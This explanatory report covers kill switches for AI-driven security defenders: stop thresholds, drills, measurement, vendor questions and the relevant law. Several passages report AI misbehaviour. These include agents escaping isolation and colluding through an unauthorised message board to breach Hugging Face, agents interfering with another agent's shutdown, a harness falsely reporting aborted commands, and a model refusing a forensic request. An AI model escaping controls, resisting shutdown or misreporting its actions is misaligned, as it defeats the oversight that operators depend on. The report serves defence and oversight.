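The protected list should include the emergency accounts, the servers that check logins, and every machine on the stop path. The list should be short because these are the systems attackers most want. Microsoft reports that after Defender began to consider which assets were critical, it disrupted attacks on high-value targets several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered it. A company that exempts those assets loses some of that benefit.

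Requiring approval for listed systems is often better than exempting them, since the defender can still propose an action for a person to approve. Narrower actions also help. Microsoft currently limits automatic isolation to workstations, not servers, and it uses more specific blocks on the addresses of compromised critical assets.

### Evidence from outside the defender

Counting the defender's actions doesn't show whether they were right. Its log lists each isolation with the model's explanation for it, so if bad data has caused the model to make mistakes, those isolations will still look justified. An empty log could mean either that the defender took no action or that the logging failed.

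Operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had the second problem on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how their alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that it had failed, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The IT staff received automatic messages that servers had gone down but didn't tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

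FirstEnergy's system was still sending accurate data to neighbouring organisations, and one of them phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it, and they used their outdated data to discount such warnings. Cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody tried this, and by 15:46 it may have been too late.

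The company in the example could run a simple check from a server that the defender can't control. Every minute, the server contacts 100 desktop computers that should always be on and counts how many fail to answer. If the defender isolates 60 of the 5,000 machines a minute, about six of the 100 will have stopped answering after five minutes. If it isolates only 20 an hour, the sample would probably show nothing for hours, so staff also need other signs, such as calls to the help desk and the account directory's count of disabled accounts.

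Outside evidence shows that something is wrong but not always what caused it. Enriquez described an incident from the spring of 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts mistook these effects for an intruder spreading through the network and called in senior managers before they learned that Defender was responsible. They needed Defender's list of actions as well as the outside signs. If machines that have gone silent are on such a list, the security system isolated them, and analysts then have to decide whether it was right to.

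A few manual checks can give strong evidence of whether the defender is responding to a real attack or is itself at fault. Suppose a quick inspection finds signs of an intruder on 60% of the machines the defender isolates in a real attack, and on none when the defender is at fault. An analyst thinks the two explanations are equally likely and has colleagues inspect three isolated machines at random. All three are clean. In a real attack, that would happen only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so the chance that the defender is at fault rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.064), or about 94%. The inspection has to use something other than the defender's own verdict.

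### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga objected in Cybernews that it is harder to know which agent to stop than to stop it. A survey by the monitoring company WanAware, cited in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, gives this some support. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to be able to gauge its effects within minutes.

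Vendors are working on better detection. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security told IT Brew that its product compares agents' reasoning and messages with approved behaviour and can then restart a single agent. He compared stopping every agent because of one to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a problem. But Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates the safety of AI projects, warned in the same article that attackers can target a monitor through the logs it reads.

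In an emergency, staff don't have to identify the misbehaving agent before stopping it. If all the defender's agents act through credentials that the company controls, an analyst can revoke the whole set, then restore the agents one at a time to see which one misbehaves. If an agent isolates one healthy machine per second, a ten-minute search for it would let it isolate 600. Phipps's comparison is also weaker for a defender that has fixed rules to fall back on, because much of the plant keeps running.

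Parnes's objection is much stronger when the damage is slow. If a defender wrongly suspends one account a week, there is no burst of suspensions for anyone to notice. Regular review of its decisions would help, but a faster switch wouldn't.

### A rule for pressing

The analyst has to compare the damage from a faulty defender with the damage from an attack that nobody is stopping. Let p be the chance that the defender is at fault and H the damage it does per minute if it is. Let q be the chance that a real attack is under way and L the extra damage the attack would do per minute without the defender. The analyst should stop the defender when

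p × H > q × L

At 02:30, ransomware has already hit one laptop, and the defender is isolating ten apparently healthy machines a minute. The analyst puts p at 60% and q at 50%, which total more than 100% because both can be true at once. A wrongly isolated machine counts as 1 unit of damage and an encrypted one as 20, since staff have to rebuild it. After a full shutdown, the attack would encrypt two more machines a minute.

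Leaving the defender on causes an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6 units a minute, while shutting it down causes an expected loss of 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20. If the only choice is on or off, the analyst should leave it on, even though it is probably faulty.

A graded stop, which falls back to fixed rules, changes the answer. Suppose the rules would block 80% of the spread, so the attack encrypts only 0.4 more machines a minute. The loss from falling back is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 units, which is less than 6, so the analyst should fall back at once.

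| Healthy machines isolated | Cost per minute of leaving it on | Cost of fixed rules | Cost of full shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 an hour | 0.2 | 4 | 20 | Leave it on |
| 10 a minute | 6 | 4 | 20 | Fixed rules |
| 60 a minute | 36 | 4 | 20 | Fixed rules, or full shutdown if they don't work |

With only an off switch, the analyst should wait until the defender is isolating more than about 33 machines a minute (20 ÷ 0.6), but the threshold falls to about seven a minute (4 ÷ 0.6) if fixed rules are available.

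The same figures support pressing the switch first and investigating afterwards. If inspecting three machines takes 15 minutes, the loss during that time is 90 units if the defender stays on and 60 if the analyst falls back. If the inspection finds an intruder, the analyst can turn the defender back on.

The result depends heavily on how fast the attack spreads. The SANS Institute estimates that AI attacks gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. If the ransomware spread even ten times as fast as in the example, falling back would cause 40 units of loss a minute, and the analyst should leave the defender on even at 60 false isolations a minute. But in the incident SANS describes alongside this estimate, the attacking agent took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full attack, so not every stage is that fast. A faulty defender may also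 be doing little to stop the attack, which would make L smaller than it seems.

Nobody will estimate four numbers well at 02:30, so the company should work through several cases in advance and print the resulting thresholds on the emergency sheet. It should also give some machines a much higher weight, because isolating a computer that controls hospital equipment does far more harm than isolating a laptop.

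### Why people hesitate

Even with a clear threshold, the person on duty may not act. On the night of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in April 2010, the crew waited for an order to disconnect the rig from the surging well. The Los Angeles Times article *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports testimony that the captain asked Winslow, a visiting manager outside the chain of command, whether to give the order. Winslow recalled answering, "If you haven't disconnected by now, please do." The attempt to disconnect then failed, so a faster order might not have saved the rig.

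The rig's rules put the installation manager in charge during drilling and the captain in charge when the rig was moving or in an emergency (World Oil, 2016). Somebody therefore had to decide that there was an emergency before it was clear who could respond to it. A company creates the same problem if the security team normally runs the defender but a crisis manager takes charge once someone declares an incident. The same role should have the authority to press the switch in both cases.

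Fear of blame is a second reason people may wait to press the switch. Many industrial employers give every worker the authority to stop unsafe work, but Safety+Health reports that some don't use it because they fear punishment, exclusion by colleagues or contradicting a supervisor. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that workers need a workplace that supports this authority, as well as the willingness to use it. These findings come from physical work, but an analyst who might take a company's defence offline by mistake has similar reasons to wait.

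After the 2003 blackout, investigators recommended protecting operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on Implementation of Recommendations* warns that retaliation can strongly discourage operators from acting in time. A company could likewise promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a stop that met the printed threshold, even if the AI defender turns out to have been right. The promise should not cover someone who presses the switch without any of the agreed signs.

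Misplaced trust is harder to deal with because the person who trusts the system feels no hesitation. FirstEnergy's operators failed to act because they believed nothing was wrong, not because they were afraid. An analyst whose defender has been right for months may assume that 400 isolations in seven minutes mean a very large attack. If the company normally sees five genuine isolations a week, the number alone is a good reason to suspect the defender. The printed sheet should therefore give the normal figure next to the threshold.

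People may be readier to act in an emergency if they can also make smaller stops. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that decisions to stop work were common, were rarely prompted by procedures, and were mostly about how to do the job rather than about preventing accidents. An analyst who often switches the defender to human approval for an hour over a minor doubt would probably find it easier to fall back to fixed rules in an emergency than one who has only ever had an emergency switch.

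## How can an organisation show that the switch works?

A company can find out whether its kill switch works only by pressing it before an emergency. A test with every service running would prove little. In the outages of 2025, operators lost their controls because a console, a login page or a network had failed, so a useful test disables them on purpose.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing don't show how an AI tool will perform in a real environment. It advises organisations to test such tools in their own environment before production use. It also advises them to test how their defence continues to work when the AI fails, gives unreliable results or is controlled by an attacker.

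### Four drills with something missing

The company with 5,000 machines could register 50 spare ones under a second account with the vendor, behind a spare firewall. The defender would have separate credentials there, so stopping it would leave the real machines protected. Staff would feed it made-up alerts that make it isolate one test machine a minute. They would also set up work that tends to continue after a stop: isolation orders for ten laptops that are switched off, two active sub-agents, an open session on a test server, and a scheduled firewall task to block an unused address.

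In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a similar exercise for telecoms companies. Staff give a test agent several harmless tasks, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraw its permission halfway through.

In each drill, the leader removes one thing and then tells the staff to stop the defender.

| What is missing | How to simulate it | What staff should fall back on |
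|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Block the console and forbid calls to the support line | Revoking credentials, then blocking the vendor's cloud at the firewall |
| Identity provider | Block its login page on the participants' computers | Local accounts on the firewall and the account directory |
| Main network | Unplug the participants' computers from the office network | The console server's mobile connection |
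| Usual staff | Send the regular analyst and engineer home with their phones off | A stand-in with the printed sheet and access to the safe |

The simulated outage has to affect the staff but leave the defender running. If testers simulate losing the vendor by cutting the test machines off from the vendor's cloud, isolation orders also stop arriving, so the drill appears to succeed even though nobody has stopped the defender.

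The vendor drill will probably fail the first time, because isolation orders can still reach laptops in people's homes. A few of the test laptops should therefore be outside the office.

Staff also need a control run in which nobody presses the switch. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents obey a halt in the middle of a task, and included control runs to confirm that the agents would otherwise have finished. Without a control run, staff could mistake a defender that had run out of alerts for one that had obeyed the switch.

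Once all four drills succeed, the company can combine them, because two things may be unavailable at once in a real emergency. It seems sensible to start with the loss of the identity provider on a night when the usual engineer is away. The SANS Institute asks security teams whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, which is a reason to hold at least one drill at a weekend.

### Cloudflare's audit and drill

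Cloudflare has done something similar to the login drill on a much larger scale. After its security controls hampered repairs in late 2025, Cloudflare audited the tools its engineers need to see what is happening, find faults and change live systems. It then built backup authorisation for 18 key services, with emergency scripts and proxies to support it.

Small teams at Cloudflare practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the whole engineering department. Cloudflare relies on automation to keep the emergency routes working and on drills to make engineers quick at using them under pressure. It also set up a communications team, which used the programme to practise updating customers.

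Cloudflare doesn't say how many routes worked at the first attempt or how long people took to use them, so its programme is more useful as a method to copy than as evidence that the routes will work in the next outage. The company in the example could copy the method on a small scale by listing every tool on the stop path, writing down how to reach each one without the identity provider, and having everyone who might be on duty try those routes.

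### What to measure

Four measurements cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Time to the last action:** the time from the analyst's decision to the last change the defender makes anywhere.
- **Actions after the stop:** the number of changes that take effect after the analyst gives the command.
- **Coverage:** the share of agents, copies and credentials that have lost the power to act.
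- **Time to restore:** the time until staff have reversed the test actions and have the defender working again.

Timing starts at the decision to stop the system because finding the key and logging in can take longer than the stop itself. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a July 2026 case in which AISI detected unusual data transfers by agents it was evaluating, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. An hour would be far too long for a security system that isolates one machine per second.

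Eurasia Review also argues that an average should never hide a stop that came too late. If four drills take 3 minutes each and a fifth takes 38, the average is 10 minutes, but such a defender could have isolated 2,280 machines during the fifth drill. The company should report the slowest result and the conditions that produced it.

Staff should count actions at the laptops, the account directory and the firewall, because the software that receives the stop signal may report success too early. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes three attempts to stop a 30-second command partway through in the author's own harness. Each time, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and made its change.

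A message can also arrive without stopping anything. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a revocation to two relay servers, each responsible for four gateways. Both relays confirmed and stored it, but the researchers had blocked one from passing it on. In each of 30 rounds, that relay's gateways let 112 of 225 test calls take effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a live agent that chose its own next steps. When the revocation was delivered normally, the gateways refused all 31 calls that the agent made afterwards. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes. A confirmed delivery is therefore poor evidence that the agent has stopped. The researchers caused the fault themselves, so the figures don't measure how often it happens.

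The coverage score doesn't count agents that are missing from the company's list, so staff should compare the list with an outside record, such as the identity provider's log of issued tokens. They also have to watch for as long as an isolation order can stay pending. If that is three days, as it can be in Microsoft's product, they should switch on some of the ten test laptops the next morning and the rest on the third day.

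Sometimes the evidence will be incomplete. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses three verdicts, which amount to "stopped", "not stopped" and "indeterminate", and never counts missing evidence as success after a timeout. Even empty queues on two systems don't prove a stop, because a message may be travelling between them.

Somebody other than the defender's operators should judge whether the switch worked. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, with records that the agents can't alter. Lu writes about environments for testing AI, but the same checks suit a defender, though they confirm only the conditions that the verifier examined.

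### Why agents need testing as a group

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should have no system access until the organisation is sure they will stop, and that the organisation must run the drill while the agents are working as a team.

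Tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. The main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were research systems with reduced safeguards, and the incident was not a failed attempt to stop them.

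A more basic reason is that sub-agents and standby copies can outlive the main agent. Lu adds that stopping the agent can trigger new work, for example if a program is set to begin a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent.

Agents may also interfere with a stop. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in controlled environments and saw agents interfere with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. A switch that revokes credentials doesn't need the agents' cooperation, so the result matters most where one agent can reach another's stop controls.

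The company could run a group drill in two parts. Staff would first start all the agents on one shared job, stop one of them and watch whether another picks up its work. They would then stop the whole group at once. In a system like the planned Cyber Shield, where agents from several organisations may cooperate, the agents' owners would have to run the drill jointly.

### How often to test

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. An engineer might change a password on the firewall and forget to replace the copy in the safe. The fault stays hidden until the next test or emergency.

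Suppose such faults arise λ times a year and the company tests every T years. On average, a fault arises about halfway between two tests and stays hidden for T/2. The share of time for which the switch is broken is therefore roughly

U ≈ λ × T / 2

If the switch develops one fault every five years, its fault rate is λ = 0.2 per year. With yearly tests, the fraction of time it is broken is U = 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1, or about 10%.

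| Time between tests | Share of time the switch is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 10% |
| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

The assumed fault rate may be too low for a switch that relies on software that changes often. With one fault a year, a switch tested monthly would be broken about 4% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose a short monthly test finds 70% of faults and only the yearly full drill finds the other 30%. The switch is then broken for 0.7 × 0.8% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.6% of the time, mostly because of faults that the monthly test misses. Improving that test would help more than running it every week.

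Testing can cause faults too. If staff forget to reset the switch after one test in 200, it stays broken until the next test. This adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance that the switch fails when needed, however often they test. A second person should check the reset before the test ends.

A run of successful drills proves less than people tend to expect. As with the defender's trial proposals, 30 successes in a row still allow a failure rate of about 10% at 95% confidence. Getting below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly drills.

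Even this is optimistic, because it treats all 30 drills as the same test. If the company held six drills with everything working and six with each of the four items missing, the failure rate under any one condition could still be as high as 39% even if all six of its drills succeeded.

Automatic tests can supply more results. A script that stops the defender on one test machine every night would produce 300 results in ten months. It would not test whether the analyst can find the key, but it can catch faults that depend on timing. Joshi advises stopping a harness at every phase, such as while a tool is running or while the harness waits to retry, and repeating some of these tests 30 times. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs for no reason that Joshi could find, and a single drill would miss a fault that occurs at that rate nine times out of ten.

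Drills alone are therefore unlikely to prove that a switch is highly reliable. They are still worth holding because each one can reveal a fault that the company can repair.

### Warned staff, live systems and old results

Staff who know about a drill in advance perform better than they would at 02:30 on an ordinary night, because they have read the sheet and have the hardware key in their pocket. The company can announce the month but keep the hour secret. A complete surprise is riskier, since the analyst may mistake the drill for an attack and wake the whole company, or mistake a real attack for a drill. The drill leader should stay within reach and have an agreed phrase that means "this is real".

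Testing on live systems can do damage. Cloudflare's kill switch took down customers' websites in December 2025, and stopping a working defender leaves systems exposed to intruders. Using the 50 test machines avoids most of this risk, but they have to resemble the company's other computers. If a fault affects 2% of the computers, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing all the affected ones (0.98⁵⁰). A better sample would include every common model, operating system and type of connection.

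A small test group also can't show what happens when 5,000 sensors reconnect, or whether the real defender's credentials are all on the list. To test these, the company has to stop the real defender now and then, with fixed rules in place and extra staff on duty. Ten minutes a month is two hours a year, which seems a small exposure compared with relying on a switch that might be broken for weeks. Staff should vary when they run the test so that an intruder can't plan around it.

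Software changes can make the results out of date. Cloudflare's deployment process for its Workers runtime service ran more than 50 times in one week. If a defender changed that often, the results of one monthly drill would be about 200 releases old by the next. Lu wants renewed checks whenever the relevant configuration changes, and Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, a wider permission and a change in delegation as reasons to reassess. The organisation can run its automatic test after every change it knows about, and every night to cover changes the vendor doesn't announce. The full drills can then stay monthly or quarterly.

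### Questions for a vendor

JetStream says that its AI Kill Switch revokes exactly the right access in a single action, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). A buyer could ask JetStream to demonstrate this on the buyer's own test machines, with several agents working on the same task.

A good account of a switch's speed includes the longest delay and the conditions under which it was measured. For example, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports that a gateway that checked for revocations every 5 seconds took at most 5.2 seconds, and 2.6 seconds on average, to refuse all requests.

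Before signing a contract, the company could ask these questions, some of which come from the Australian Signals Directorate's list:

- Does the stop cover the vendor's own defender, including its sub-agents and standby copies?
- What is the longest time the vendor has measured from the command to the last action, and how busy was the system?
- What happens to orders that are already waiting for machines that are offline?
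- Which outside models, cloud providers and login services does the stop need, and what happens when each one fails?
- Which parts of the stop work today, and which does the vendor only plan?
- Can the customer disable the AI without calling the vendor, and what protection remains afterwards?
- May the customer hold drills without notice, and will the vendor's emergency staff take part at night?
- Does the vendor retest the stop after each change to the model or the harness, and does it share the results?
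- Where can the customer get a record of actions after a stop that the defender can't alter?
- When did the stop last fail, in a test or in a real incident, and what did the vendor change?

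## What do laws and official guidance require?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not yet require a company to have a kill switch for its own AI security system. Government cyber agencies recommend being able to stop AI agents, but give little advice on what the stopping mechanism may depend on. Financial trading rules come closest to legally requiring an independent kill switch, and regulators wrote them years before AI agents came into use.

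### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in the supply of water or electricity. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

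These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Most defenders will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and isn't binding by itself, but this one is quite clear. A product with a second function could still be covered, such as a water company's system that looks for intruders and also closes valves when the pressure rises. A system that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might count as workplace monitoring, which the Act lists separately.

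Article 14 doesn't require the stop mechanism to be independent of the AI system. A button in the vendor's web console could arguably satisfy it, even if the button depended on the company's identity provider and a working harness. The requirement to halt in a safe state is also hard to apply, because an AI security system has no obvious safe state.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, which appears in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The guidance is non-binding and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers let people monitor an agent and interrupt it during a task. They also recommend that, in uncertain cases, an agent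 stop by default and refer the decision to a person.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An AI defender that can suspend the finance director's account without approval is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The guidance applies independence to monitoring but not to the kill switch. It recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Agents should not be able to write to those logs or change their own privileges. These measures would help an analyst notice a faulty defender and would prevent the defender from widening its own powers, but they would not guarantee that the analyst could log in to stop it.

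*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the other Australian guide of May 2026, deals directly with security tools and is also voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors which outside models, services and data sources their AI depends on, and how customers can restrict or disable the AI if their risk tolerance or operating conditions change. It also suggests asking how portable the AI's capabilities are if the customer changes vendors, which matters if a vendor withdraws a product.

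The interim advice that Britain's NCSC published on 20 August 2026 comes closest to describing an independent stop. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the advice is for people who design and operate environments for AI agents, in organisations of all sizes and in the public sector. It has no legal force, and formal guidance will replace it. Graham Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent. The NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

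Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports two further recommendations. Organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and should separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. A stop built this way would still work after many faults in the model or the harness. It could still fail if the identity provider failed, because neither account mentions a separate login for the stop. The company with 5,000 machines would also need its vendor's help, since the harness connects to the model inside the vendor's cloud.

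Some of the NCSC's advice is hard to apply to a defender. The agency wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, and the strictest level of sandbox allows no external network access. But a defender has to reach thousands of machines to do its job. Turner also reports that the NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. But the company in the example relies on its defender most at night.

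The British advice and several bills in the US Congress followed a summer of incidents, most prominently the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* also mentions a government-backed safety assessment that month, in which researchers found 19 cases of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project.

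### Automated trading: an older duty to stop

Long before AI agents existed, trading firms used software that acts faster than people can follow. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. Its compliance staff must have either direct access to this "kill functionality" or constant contact with someone who does. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Once a year, it must test whether its systems and emergency controls can withstand heavy load, for example twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

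A companion regulation, 2017/584, required exchanges and other venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders at its request, including when the firm was technically unable to cancel them itself. Together, the two regulations created a stop with considerable independence from the firm, because a fault in the firm's software would not disable the exchange's control.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, 2010) requires brokers to have automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, but it doesn't specifically require a kill switch. With narrow exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer who sends orders through the broker can't loosen them. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives,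 proposed requiring kill switches in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles instead.

An independent kill switch is easier to arrange for trading than for an AI-driven security system, because a firm's orders pass through a limited number of exchanges that are legally required to help. A security system acts on thousands of machines, and a customer who wants the vendor to cancel queued commands generally has to rely on the contract.

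### Bills in Congress and a law in California

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would bind a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to others, for example as a hosted service;
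- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would not cover the company in the example, because it only uses its defender and doesn't offer it to others. It might cover a large security vendor. Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, reads the bill as aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them.

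The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the department could order any of these steps. It would then have to verify compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection. These checks would be a form of independent testing, but the bill doesn't require the shutdown mechanism itself to be independent of the system it stops.

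Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which it would have to be reintroduced. According to the article, the bill may not cover a case like the July breach because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

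WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other House proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would give a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the task of working out how to find AI agents and keep them under control. This second bill could be more useful to ordinary companies because the resulting guidelines would cover how organisations track and monitor the agents they use.

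US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's concern that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay. The objection blocked passage by unanimous consent, but the bill could still go through the ordinary process.

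California came close to such a mandate in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He turned to a panel of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting. A later state law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to have a shutdown capability.

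| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover a company's defender? | Does it require a stop? | Does it require independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Six-agency guidance | Nobody | Yes, if it uses AI agents | Recommends interruption during tasks | Only recommends it for monitoring |
| Australian guide to AI in cyber defence | Nobody | Yes | Suggests asking vendors about one | Suggests asking about dependencies |
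| British interim advice | Nobody | Yes, if it uses AI agents | Recommends an immediate halt | Partly, through network controls |
| EU trading rules | Trading firms and venues | No | Yes | In part, through the venue's control |
| US market access rule | Brokers | No | Requires automatic limits | Yes, from the broker's customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody yet; it would bind large AI companies | Only through its supplier | Yes | No |
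| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | No | No | No |

### When somebody else stops the defender

These bills concern the power to stop a model, and one model may run many customers' defenders at once. If a developer or a government withdraws the model, those customers all lose part of their defence, even those whose own defender has worked properly.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic disabled both models late on Friday, 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for every customer, not only foreign nationals, to make sure it complied. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of 30 June that the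 department had lifted the controls. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts that customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

If the company's defender had used Fable 5, the harness would have sent the next alert to the model that Friday night and received an error. The defender would have chosen no new actions, although its queued orders could still have gone out. The company would in effect have fallen back to fixed rules for 19 days, starting at a time somebody else had chosen.

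A vendor can prepare for a model's withdrawal by having the harness switch automatically to a second model, but this makes withdrawal a less reliable way to stop the defender. If a government withdrew the first model because it was attacking the wrong targets, the harness might give the second model the same alerts, tools and credentials within seconds. It is safer if the second model can only propose actions until staff have tested it. The company's own kill switch should revoke credentials or cut connections, so that it works whichever model is in use.

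A model can also become unavailable for a single task. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, recounts that when Hugging Face investigated the July breach, its main cloud model refused a forensic request. Moving the work to a model with downloadable weights delayed the company's response. Analysing an attack can look like preparing one, so the House bill's power to suspend a "use pattern" could also affect defenders by mistake.

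### Who should have the final say?

The main argument for giving outsiders power over these systems is that the systems can harm others. An AI defender that follows an intruder into a supplier's network endangers a company that never agreed to use it and cannot turn it off. The defender's owner may be asleep, or may believe the defender is right. TechTarget quotes Bhargava's point that one company's autonomous AI can put other companies at risk. The developer may also be the first to see that the same fault has appeared at 50 customers, and only the party that runs the model can stop it everywhere at once. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a government power to slow a system down as well as shut it down, so an order need not end all use.

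The case for the operator is that outsiders can't see what a stop will do locally. A hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack and a shop with a quiet network would lose the same model at the same moment. The House bill only partly addresses this. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system. After an emergency order, however, the developer would only have to notify users as far as practicable. The developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force while the department took up to five days to decide. The bill gives the developer's customers no such right, so a hospital could lose its AI defense for a week without a formal way to object.

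Cisco Talos calls for "operational sovereignty", by which it means that the organisation decides what its AI may do. It describes four ways to achieve this:

- run a model on the company's own hardware;
- rent computing power for a model the company chooses;
- keep the cloud model, but send refused requests to a smaller one under the company's control;
- share a model with other organisations in the same industry.

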